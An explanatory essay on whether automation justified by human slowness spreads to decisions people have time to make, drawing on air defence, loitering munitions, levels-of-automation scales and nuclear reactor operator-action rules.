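# Does automation justified by speed spread to decisions that people have time to make?

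## Automated decisions and the time available for them

A machine has automated authority when it is permitted to act on its own decision rather than advise a person who then acts. Protective devices on power lines have this authority, and so do some ship defences against missiles. The usual justification in both cases is that a machine must decide because the event would be over before a person could respond (the "speed argument").

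Machines now also make, or help to make, decisions that can wait, such as whom to attack, which shares to hold, who receives a benefit and which experiment to run next. People who study automation disagree about how automating fast decisions affects slow ones. One view is that accepting a speed argument once makes it easier to automate more widely. Another is that the argument is limited to fast decisions, because it gives no reason to automate where people have time. A third is that competition makes slow decisions urgent, and a fourth is that organisations automate slow decisions to save money and handle large volumes of work, and that speed is a minor reason. The disputed process, called creep, is the spread of automated authority from decisions people are too slow to make to decisions they have time to make, as a result of the first grant of authority.

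### Who acts, and who can stop it

Take an imaginary dam with a spillway gate and a computer that measures the water behind it and forecasts the inflow. Opening the gate too late endangers the dam, and opening it needlessly floods the fields downstream. The owner can connect the computer to the gate in four ways:

- The computer only advises. It recommends opening the gate, and an engineer goes to the controls and does it, or doesn't.
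- The computer acts after approval. It prepares the opening, and the gate moves once the engineer presses a key. The usual name for this is a human in the loop.
- The computer acts unless stopped. It announces that the gate will open in ten minutes, and the gate opens if the engineer does nothing. This is a human on the loop.
- The computer acts alone. The gate opens and nobody is in a position to stop it, which puts the human out of the loop.

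Debates about autonomous weapons often use the "loop" vocabulary. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes definitions of all three terms from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. It objects to the last, "human-out-of-the-loop", which covers robots that select targets and deliver force with no human input. The article points out that even a land mine has a designer who set the trigger weight and a soldier who chose where to bury it, and it proposes "human-starts-the-loop" as a better description. A plainer term is advance authorisation, meaning that a person decides beforehand under what conditions a machine may act. Suppose an engineer writes a rule in March that a gate opens at a certain water level, and the gate opens at midnight in June. Nobody could have stopped it that night, but the engineer had already decided that it should open at that level. How far her decision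 covers that night depends on how well the rule fits the conditions.

### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers have a finer scale for the same thing. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. Most later writers use a condensed version, reproduced in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) and paraphrased below.

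| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
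| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

At levels 2 to 4, the system advises the dam's engineer. The engineer is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upwards. Levels 7 and above differ mainly in what the engineer learns about the decision afterwards.

Only level 6 mentions time, and its wording has changed. In the fuller original, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed version gives the person a "restricted time to veto", which is quite a different safeguard. Johnson and colleagues also note that the original diagram of the steps at this level has no stop function, although the arrangement depends on one.

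Their other criticisms matter for any claim that automation has spread. The 1978 table described "a single elemental decisive step", such as one opening of one gate, but later writers applied it to whole systems and teams. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A dam computer can therefore stay at level 7 while its task grows from one gate on one night to the whole reservoir for a season. The order of the levels is also doubtful. A level 3 computer that filters the options may have more influence than its rank suggests if the person has no other way to learn what the options were. Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

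Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) dealt with part of this by splitting a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each function can have its own level of automation. The dam computer might read the gauges and make the forecast on its own, suggest a gate setting for approval, and leave the engineer to turn the wheel. The split helps to locate automated authority, which lies in the last two functions. A machine that performs only the first two changes what people know but is not authorised to act on that information.

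The same approach now extends to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the five levels that Feng and colleagues (2025) propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* back through the 2000 model to the undersea scale. The levels describe the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who only monitors. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. Developers can give the same agent more autonomy or less, just as someone has to grant any automated system its authority.

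### From milliseconds to weeks

The fastest automated decision in common use is made by the protective relay, a device that detects a fault on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open. *Line protective relays suitable for systems with a high penetration of unconventional sources*, a paper from the power engineers' association CIGRE, reports that the newest relays routinely trip in about 1 to 5 milliseconds. This figure measures the relay's speed rather than how long the fault could safely wait, but the difference hardly matters here because a person's simplest reaction takes around 200 milliseconds.

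The time available to intercept a missile ranges from seconds to about a minute. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers about 20 kilometres in a minute, so a ship that first detects one at that distance has at most a minute to respond. Some missiles are faster and leave less time.

Aircraft collision warnings fall in a similar range. According to 2024 slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the cockpit system issues a command to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. In the technical manual *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a typical command comes about 25 seconds before that point, and the pilot is expected to act within about 5 seconds. The pilot has only a small part of the 25 seconds to decide because the aircraft needs time to change height.

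Power dispatch, the decision about how much each power station should generate, has to be made within minutes. For target approval, the article on The Cove estimates that operators of drone strikes have "minutes to hours" to decide whether to fire. A decision on a benefit claim can usually take days or weeks, though a claimant with no money for food needs one sooner. These times vary considerably between operators and programmes, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

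### The speed argument as an inequality

Two quantities are in play. Time needed is how long a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act. Time available is how long the decision can wait before waiting itself causes the harm. The speed argument applies when

**time needed > time available.**

Suppose a flash flood reaches a dam 20 minutes after the first warning, and the engineer on call needs 40 minutes to arrive, check the forecast and open the gate. She cannot act in time, so the owner has a reason to let a computer open it. In spring, melting snow fills the same reservoir over three weeks. The engineer still needs only 40 minutes, or perhaps two days if she consults the towns downstream, so speed is no longer a reason to automate the decision. There may be other reasons, such as better forecasts or lower costs. But the owner has to argue for those separately, and the flash flood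 is no evidence for them.

The article on The Cove defends weapons that act without further approval in engagements too fast for people, but it holds that a human in the loop is the only acceptable arrangement when speed is not key, as in drone strikes.

Even where the inequality holds, the argument also depends on the premise that a machine acting in time does better than a person acting late or nobody acting at all. That premise fails, for example, when a gate opens on a false reading and floods the fields.

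The time available for a decision and the time a person needs can both change. A gauge further upstream might give an extra hour's warning, and remote controls might cut the engineer's 40 minutes to five. The collision warning works partly by reducing the time the pilot needs. The computer detects the other aircraft and selects the manoeuvre, so the pilot only has to carry it out, which can be done in a few seconds. Advice from a computer can therefore make people fast enough that speed is no longer a reason to let the computer act on its own. Advance authorisation instead lets people make the decision earlier, when they are not in a hurry.

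Keeping a human on the loop, with the power to veto a machine's actions, is a weaker compromise than it looks. A veto also takes time, so people who are too slow to approve an action may well be too slow to stop it. The person watching has to notice that the machine is about to make a mistake, and understand why, before the action is complete. The article on The Cove argues that in a fast engagement the person will often be too late.

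Whether people have time to decide depends largely on what counts as deciding. They are nearly always fast enough if only the seconds it takes to press a button count, but almost never if every target requires a full inquiry. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, give the example of a fighter pilot who may have only seconds to choose whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, using only sensor data. In their view, the pilot still has meaningful control. Their conditions are that operators make informed and conscious decisions, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the action is lawful, and that designers have tested the weapon and operators are properly trained. Much of the time needed in such a case is spent beforehand, in testing and training.

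### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that because people act more slowly than machines, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall but reacts too late to avoid hitting it.

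Wiener's argument concerns information as well as reflexes. He reasoned that control is a feedback process, which fails if a person lacks either the power to act or the information about when to act. He compared lacking the information to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles work but patients cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. When a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late, even if the off switch works.

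One of his examples unfolds slowly. A factory programmed for maximum output keeps making bottles, and the owner goes bankrupt over the unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had months to act but needed even longer, because the time needed includes noticing and understanding the problem. The speed argument may therefore apply to slow events as well as fast ones. If a machine's workings become harder to follow, people need more time, and this can come to exceed the time available even for decisions that once left them plenty.

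An advocate of automation can argue that because people are too slow, the machine should decide. Wiener started from the same premise but concluded that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance, because criticism made after the task is finished cannot prevent the harm.

### What counts as creep, and what counts as a limit that held

Suppose the dam's owner gives the computer control of the gate for flash floods, and ten years later the computer also schedules the spring releases. The sequence alone doesn't establish creep. Four things have to be true:

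1. People first granted the authority because they were too slow to decide themselves.
2. The authority later covered decisions that people had time for.
3. A link between the two is traceable: the same system, the same rule, an appeal to precedent, or a stated reason.
4. Cost, volume or accuracy do not explain the change equally well.

The first condition requires evidence from the time of the grant. An owner who bought the computer to save wages and only later started talking about floods does not meet it. The second condition excludes much real automation. If the owner removes the engineer's veto during flash floods, the computer gains authority, but over the same fast decision as before. Minutes of a meeting would satisfy the third condition if they recorded someone arguing that the computer had handled floods for ten years and could surely manage the snowmelt. Evidence that the owner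 had switched on a wider setting in the same software would also satisfy it.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply because a decision can be automated for several reasons at once. Extending the software to spring releases may be cheap because it was already bought for flood emergencies. If neighbouring dams that never automated their flood response automated their spring releases in the same year, then automating flood response probably contributed little. A rough way to tell volume from speed is to ask whether hiring more people would solve the problem. Extra staff can clear a backlog of benefit claims, but they can't enable a person to catch a line fault in five milliseconds.

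Evidence against creep needs a standard too, since the absence of automation proves little by itself. A limit has held if it restricts automated authority, if crossing it was technically possible, if it came under pressure, and if it still stands. A ban on something no machine can do has not been tested, and neither has a rule that nobody wanted to break. Pressure might come from a budget, a rival, a military commander or an accident that a faster response would have prevented. The record should show that someone proposed crossing the limit or had an evident interest in doing so. The limit must also still stand in practice as well as in wording. If the rule at the dam requires an engineer to approve each spring release, and the engineer approves every one unread, the limit has not held, because the computer is scheduling the releases.

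## The view that speed arguments open the way to wider automation

People who hold this view can accept that the speed argument, strictly applied, covers only fast decisions, but they doubt that this limit will restrain anyone for long. The legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, describes the general worry using examples from legislation. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that other people will make decision B, which that person opposes. Even if there is a sensible place to draw a line between A and B, the people in charge later may not draw it there, and they are often not the people who approved A.

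The claim is about likelihood. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another article on slippery slopes, describes one step as making the next more likely, not inevitable. A single case therefore can't prove or refute the view, whether automation spread or a limit held. But its proponents still need to explain how the first grant of authority causes later ones, and they offer several explanations.

### Practice sets a precedent

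*Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) studies how armed forces come to regard a way of using force as normal. Bode and Huelss define a norm as a standard of what is appropriate. States can create one deliberately, by negotiating a treaty, or by doing something for years until it seems acceptable. In their example, no treaty approved the targeted killing of individuals abroad, but having armed drones appears to have made some states see it as acceptable. They worry that engineers and armies will settle what is normal for autonomous weapons in the same way, before diplomats have discussed it.

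Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked for such a norm in air defence because at least 89 militaries use air defence systems and have automated them for decades. Their catalogue of 28 systems dating from the 1970s onwards covers the short-range guns and missiles that are a ship's last defence, longer-range systems that protect an area, and defences against ballistic missiles. They described each system's upgrades and automatic functions. Where they could find figures, they also recorded the time from detecting a target to firing in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much room is left for a person to act. The reported response time is around six seconds for many of the short-range systems and nine to ten seconds for the Russian S-400, which can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts then examined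 in detail five incidents in which air defences shot down three airliners and two friendly military aircraft.

Bode and Watts found that people lost control gradually, as successive software updates transferred tasks to the machine and operators went from controlling the system to supervising it. Their remaining job was small but extremely hard, since they had to notice within seconds that a complicated system was making a mistake. Bode and Watts call this control meaningless in two senses, since operators cannot deliberate in the time they have and their control means less than it once did. They conclude that states now tacitly accept this reduced role as appropriate.

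Even opponents of autonomous weapons have accepted some of these systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against such weapons, said in a 2020 document quoted by Bode and Watts that the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. Its reasons were that the systems operate in fairly controlled environments and target munitions rather than people, and that a person can override them.

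The effect of this acceptance depends on the principle that people take from it. Volokh discusses cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph those who break traffic laws, and others that it may record everything people do in public. People may forget the original debate while the cameras remain, and advocates of a later law can then cite the cameras in support of the broader principle. Missile defence also supports a narrow principle, that a machine may fire at incoming munitions when people are too slow, and a broad one, that a person with a stop button is enough control, whatever the target and however long the decision could wait.

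If practice works as a precedent, later advocates should cite missile defence to support automation more broadly. There is some sign of this in a 2020 statement by the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which Watts quotes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the British Parliament. The delegation pointed to decades of "substantial State practice in using autonomous functions and features in weapon systems". The quoted sentence covers autonomous functions in general and doesn't single out urgent decisions, but it does appeal to past practice in a debate about future weapons. On its own, it doesn't show that anyone automated a slower decision as a result.

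### Less time for the people one level up

Fast machines can also reduce the time people have to make other decisions. Suppose a river manager coordinates four dams above a town. When engineers opened the gates by hand, each opening took about 40 minutes, which gave the manager time to tell one dam to hold its water back. The owner then automates the gates to deal with flash floods, so they open within a minute of a forecast. Two dams can now release water towards the town before the manager has finished reading the first message. The floods are no faster than before, but the manager is now too slow to coordinate the dams, so the owner has a speed argument for automating the coordination as well.

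If this view is right, automated decision-making should spread up an organisation one level at a time, with people at each level citing the speed of the level below to justify it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes something similar in military targeting. Officers use AI systems to sort data and suggest courses of action, and the faster process leaves them less time to use their own judgement.

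Fast automation can also give people more time to decide. A protective relay that cuts off a faulty power line within milliseconds usually leaves the rest of the grid working, so grid operators have minutes to rearrange the flow of power. Without the relay, they would face a much larger emergency. Fast automation gives people time when it settles the problem, but takes time from them when it creates a new decision for somebody else. The gates in the example take time from people because each release affects what the other dams should do.

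### Cheap next steps and small ones

A machine that an organisation has already paid for is cheap to use for something else. Volokh illustrates this with an imaginary vote on street cameras. Suppose that 20% of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras but no face recognition, and 60% want both. Suppose also that 30% of the people in each of the last two groups would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for plain cameras then receives

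**0.7 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 56%.**

A proposal for cameras with face recognition would have received only 42% support at the start. But once the city has installed the cameras, the expense is no longer an objection, and 60% support adding face recognition, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The voters who wanted only plain cameras helped to bring about the result they liked least.

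Volokh invented these figures to show that the slope is possible, and it would not occur with a different mix of opinions. His reasoning applies readily to machines. An owner who has bought sensors, motors and software to open a gate in a flash flood has already paid for most of what the spring releases require. After a few years the staff have also corrected the early errors, so people who feared a botched introduction have less to fear from an extension.

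Small steps also attract little resistance. Volokh argues that voters and legislators have limited time, so they tend to ignore a change that looks minor, or defer to experts about it. Journalists would rather cover something new than the sixth or seventh step in a series. People who object risk looking petty or extreme. Software updates fit this pattern because each one can be presented as maintenance.

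If both effects are real, organisations that already run an automated system for emergencies should automate their slower decisions sooner than similar organisations that don't. They should also do it in increments, often on the same equipment. Bode and Watts's catalogue records increments, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether having the first system led to the later automation.

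Equipment is just as cheap to extend to other decisions if the owner bought it to save wages, so the low cost of extending it does not show that the speed argument in particular is to blame. The speed argument contributes to wider automation only if, without it, people would have refused to buy the machine or would have given it less authority. That seems plausible for weapons and less so for office software.

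Volokh's account also suggests ways to prevent the second step. The city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, or a constitutional rule could prohibit that step. The dam's owner could fit a controller that is connected to the gates only during a declared flood. People who fear the second step can then support the first with less worry.

### Skills that people stop using

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but after a long period of watching a machine do it, the same person may overcorrect and make the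 process swing around its target.

Operators also lose track of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant manually might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Watching the machine doesn't make up for it, because even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the computer decides faster and on more information than a person could, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

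All this raises the time needed in the inequality. Suppose a dam engineer who opens gates every week can judge a rising reservoir in 40 minutes. After ten years of a computer handling the floods, she may need three hours, or may have retired and left a successor who never learned. Two hours, once ample time to decide, is now too short. The owner can truthfully say that people are too slow, although the earlier automation made them slow.

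Organisations can also lose skill because managers see less reason to pay for it. Bode and Watts recount that between the Gulf wars of 1991 and 2003, the US Army became so confident in the automatic mode of its Patriot air defence system that it reduced its crews' experience and training. Patriot batteries then shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

People who use Bainbridge's work to predict that automation will spread assume that operators who lose their skills go on to hand over further decisions. Bainbridge did not argue this, and one of her examples counts against it. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her remedies also point away from more automation. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on simulators if that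 was impossible, and she thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge insisted on an automatic response only for failures that develop within a few seconds. If no reliable one was available and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. She accepted the speed argument for very fast events but gave reasons to keep people practised for slower ones. It is less certain whether training is enough. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" in Bainbridge's sense, to mean a solution that makes its problem worse, and apply the term to reliance on training and procedures as well as to automation.

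### What people call urgent

The meaning of "time-critical" may broaden even where nothing else changes. A dam's rulebook might first apply the term to a flood that arrives within 20 minutes. A later edition might apply it to any rise that needs a decision before the next shift, and managers might eventually describe the whole snowmelt season as time-critical because late releases cost money. The owner still gives the original reason for automation, but it covers more decisions because few people ask how many minutes "time-critical" means.

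A researcher could compare documents from different years to check whether the same term has come to cover longer intervals. A rule that states the limit in seconds or minutes should be harder to stretch than one that says "urgent". Bode and Watts do not compare documents in this way, but they are suspicious of the vocabulary. They put the "need" for faster reactions in quotation marks and liken it to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because states that build faster weapons in response to it give others a reason to do the same.

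Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, made an older argument about necessity. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he attacked the common claim that computers had arrived "just in time" to rescue governments, banks and armies from tasks that had grown too large for people. In his view, computers had preserved institutions that would otherwise have had to change. Without computers, for example, a welfare system overwhelmed by its paperwork might have passed decisions to local communities, where people could use their own judgement, but computers let it stay centralised. Once an institution had reorganised around computers, it really could not do without them, and people took this as proof that computers had been necessary all along.

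Weizenbaum's point applies to any claim that a person "cannot decide in time", because the deadline often depends on how an organisation has arranged its work, and it could have arranged it differently. But the pressure in his main examples came from the size and complexity of the work, and more clerks might have relieved some of it. He therefore supports the idea that institutions adapt to their machines and cannot easily go back better than he supports the idea that they first automated for speed.

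### Nuclear weapons and presidential power

If the view is right about how people reason, the same spread should occur when a person, rather than a machine, is given authority because there is no time to consult others. The historian Garry Wills, in *Bomb Power* (2010), argued that this happened to the American presidency. A nuclear attack might leave a president only minutes to respond, too little time to consult Congress, so the president alone came to hold the power to launch. Wills thought that this power changed the whole office. If a president may destroy another country without asking anyone, it seems odd to require permission for smaller wars, or to withhold secrets from the president that might bear on the survival of the United States.

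Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, made a related case in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that nuclear weapons took the decision to go to war away from Congress and from the citizens who would once have had to agree to fight. Congress last formally declared war in 1942, before the bomb existed, although presidents have since had weeks or months to consider some of the wars they entered. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Scarry disputed that urgency requires people to stop deliberating. People who learn resuscitation think in advance so that they can act at once. This is a form of advance authorisation, and it suggests that people need not hand a decision to a single person or a machine, even when the deadline is short.

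The parallel makes the psychology of creep more believable, but the growth of presidents' power to use force alone has other explanations. Presidents sent marines to Nicaragua and Haiti without a declaration of war decades before anyone built a nuclear weapon. After 1945 the United States also kept a large standing army and joined permanent alliances, which made it easier for a president to act alone. Wills and Scarry show how a power justified by the need to decide within minutes could lend support to powers exercised over months, but they cannot easily separate that influence from the other effects of the Cold War.

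### From air defence to slower weapons

Bode and Watts offer the most systematic evidence for the view, and it clearly meets the first of the four conditions for creep. The makers of short-range naval defences automated them in the 1970s because existing defences seemed to react too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The evidence does not meet the second condition, that the authority later covered decisions people had time to make, because the study covers only air defence, where decisions take seconds or perhaps a minute. When the operator's role in such a system shrinks, the same fast decision becomes more automated. Patriot comes closest to an exception, since the upgrade that enabled it to intercept ballistic missiles reportedly required more automation, and crews also use it against slower aircraft. But one Patriot crew in 2003 had only about a minute to decide whether to fire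 at an aircraft.

The evidence has other limits, several of which Bode and Watts point out. They relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, which contain more information about what a system can do than about what commanders allow. They call their entries indicative rather than definite. They also chose some systems because of well-known disasters, so the incidents cannot show how often operators lose control. Not all the incidents involved excessive trust in machines. When the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew disregarded instruments that were correct. The study therefore establishes a precedent that somebody could cite in favour of automating slower decisions, but it does not show whether anybody acted on that precedent.

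Bode's 2025 paper can serve as a reply, because it extends the argument beyond air defence to loitering munitions, uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. At least 15 militaries have them. The models designed for use against people can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or where. Many appear to have a latent ability to attack without a person's approval, although most manufacturers describe them as keeping a human in or on the loop. Bode fears that armies at war will eventually use this ability.

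A person could make a decision in six hours, so loitering munitions come much closer to meeting the second condition than a gun that must fire within six seconds. The link to air defence is weaker. Companies were already developing loitering munitions in the 1980s, soon after the first automatic naval guns entered service, and Bode does not quote a designer or a government citing one to justify the other. Armies may also want automation because an enemy can jam the operator's connection to the weapon, which is a reason that applies however much time the operator has. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack without a person's supervision, which its manufacturer denies. Watts quotes the panel as saying that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data connection to the operator.

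Bode also adds AI decision support, which extends the argument to the earlier and often slower stages of choosing targets. These systems only advise, so using one does not by itself give a machine authority, but Bode argues that keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee much control. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement and to prefer acting to waiting, and the system leaves them less time to resist either tendency. Only case-by-case evidence can show whether officers approve the suggestions without reading them, and most public reporting covers a few cases, chiefly an American programme and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

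The third condition, a traceable link, is especially hard for this view to meet. Bode describes the norm as the unintended product of many states' habits over decades. If so, there may be few documents in which anyone uses missile defence to justify automating a slower weapon. That would explain a lack of evidence for the link, but the view would still need that evidence.

Bächle and Bareis (2025) write in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that weapons completely beyond human control are still largely a conceptual possibility. Navies introduced automatic guns more than four decades ago, so this assessment is hard to reconcile with the version of the view in which that precedent leads to removing people altogether. It fits better with Bode's version, in which a person stays at the controls but has less and less to decide.

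## The view that a speed argument limits itself

At the dam, the speed argument justifies automating the response to a flash flood but not the spring releases, which people have time to decide on. Anyone who cites the flood as a precedent for the releases has to drop the premise that justified automation, which was that people couldn't respond in time. On this view, the argument limits itself because people can write the boundary between the two cases into a rule or build it into the equipment.

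Supporters can agree with Volokh that later decision-makers often ignore sensible lines. They reply that an inspector can use a clock to check a line defined in minutes, and that anyone who wants to cross it has to admit that speed is no longer the reason for automating. If they are right, we should expect people to keep making slow decisions for decades, even where automating them would be cheap or would improve safety.

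### Different weapons, different control

Horowitz and Scharre point out that human control of weapons already varies with the time available. Lawyers, staff officers and commanders may review a planned strike on a fixed target, while soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. At least 30 countries have defences that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without approval for each shot, because people may be too slow to respond. People set the rules of engagement for these systems, decide when to activate them and can switch them off. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. They contrast it with an imaginary person who fires every shot by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target.

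This is roughly the pattern that a self-limiting speed argument would produce, but Horowitz and Scharre's standard doesn't set a firm boundary. They consider a definition of human control impractical if it would rule out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. Their standard could therefore loosen as military practice does, which is what Bode and Huelss worry about.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose something stricter. By default, a person would choose each target, with a computer suggesting options at most. States could agree on exceptions, each written as an if-then rule for a type of weapon in a type of setting:

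- A machine may fire unless a person stops it only if it defends against objects, such as incoming shells.
- A machine may select targets for a person to approve if people already chose them when planning the attack, or if no civilians are present, as on the high seas.
- Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms should normally be under the strictest control, because they are harder to predict.
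- A machine may not fire unsupervised, unless the time and area are so restricted that its choice of target is really that of the person who launched it.

Speed helps to explain why defences against shells need an exception, but these conditions limit the exception by target, place and machine, not by how much time people have to decide. An army that found infantry combat too fast for people would still not be allowed to automate it.

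The drawback is that states would have to agree on the exceptions, and rules that a single government makes for itself are easier to change. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not to select people as targets. Senior officials could override the directive. Amoroso and Tamburrini also describe a military taking authority back from a machine. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile searched for targets by itself within an area that a person had marked out. Searching this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

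### The first 30 minutes of a reactor accident

Nuclear regulators set the boundary between automatic and human action in minutes. When a pipe breaks or a pump fails, automatic systems can shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling. Designers have to show that these systems would keep the plant safe for a set period even if the operators did nothing, and they may count on the operators only after that. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, puts the period at about 30 minutes for accidents that a plant is designed to withstand. The association of Western European regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency use the same figure, and the agency suggests 60 minutes for work outside the control room.

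Operators may act sooner. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct safety action. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once.

The 30 minutes begin when the operators first receive a signal that the plant needs a safety action. They cover noticing the problem, diagnosing it and planning a response, and the time to carry out the plan comes on top. The calculation amounts to

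**margin = deadline − (alarm time + diagnosis time or 30 minutes, whichever is longer + action time),**

where the deadline is the last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.

Suppose an alarm sounds one minute into an accident and the operators must finish responding by minute 50. They need an estimated 12 minutes to work out what to do and 6 minutes to do it, but the calculation allows 30 minutes for the first step instead of 12. The margin is 50 − (1 + 30 + 6) = 13 minutes, so the designer may rely on the operators. If the deadline is minute 35, the margin is −2 minutes, and the designer has to automate the action or change the plant. The operators would still probably finish by minute 19, which is 16 minutes before that deadline.

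The rule therefore gives machines some decisions that people probably have time to make. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The extra time is a sensible precaution against error in a reactor, but speed alone doesn't justify it. ONR also accepts shorter times for very simple tasks, such as a crane driver stopping the crane.

The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets shorter periods that depend on how rare the accident is. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes the method in an early draft of the standard. The designer takes the time from the start of the event until the plant would exceed a design limit, then subtracts the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needs to take effect. If the remainder is shorter than the standard's allowances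 for diagnosis and action, the designer automates the action. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the allowances in the 1994 edition, which the table shows for an action that takes one manipulation, such as turning a single switch. Each further manipulation adds a minute.

| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total |
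|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 2 min | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 4 min | 14 min |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 min | 6 min | 26 min |

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, consider 30 minutes too cautious. If a pipe that draws off reactor coolant breaks, the standard would let operators deal with it after 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how common the designer assumes such breaks are. The US regulator lets designers count on operators after 10 minutes in an American reactor design, but the designers of Korean plants based on it assume 30. So the boundary depends on how cautious people are as well as on how fast the accident develops.

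Operators can take a first action much sooner than any of these figures suggest. Beare and colleagues timed 24 teams from three utilities as they dealt with ten malfunctions on a simulator. The average time to the first relevant action ranged from 7 seconds to about 3 minutes, depending on the malfunction. The times had no systematic relation to the malfunction's severity, which the draft used to set its allowances. But the study timed first actions rather than full diagnoses, and crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

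### Whether the reactor rule has moved

The American allowances for diagnosis stayed at 5, 10 and 20 minutes from the draft that Beare and colleagues used in 1982 until at least the 1994 edition. In between, a working group reviewed new industry data to see whether the standard needed changing, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* (1991). The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), contains methods for calculating and validating the times people need.

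The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered automating slower actions and decided against it. In 1978 it began considering whether to automate more of what operators did in an accident. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, staff assumed in a 1982 evaluation that new criteria would automate half of the operators' short-term actions and 20% of their long-term ones. They expected automatic controls to fail about once in 10,000 attempts, and trained operators to fail once in 100 attempts during the stressful early phase and once in 1,000 later. They estimated that automating the long-term actions would prevent more radiation exposure than automating the short-term ones, partly because operators performed a larger share of the long-term work.

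The case for automating the long-term actions therefore rested on reliability rather than speed. In 2000 the NRC closed the question without adding requirements. Its staff concluded that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern, and that further automation would not be cost-effective. The commission's safety advisers agreed (ACRS, *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17*, 2000). The NRC had a safety reason to automate slower actions but relied on training people instead, which comes close to an example of the limit holding. But cost was part of its reasoning, so the episode doesn't show that the speed argument itself restrained the agency.

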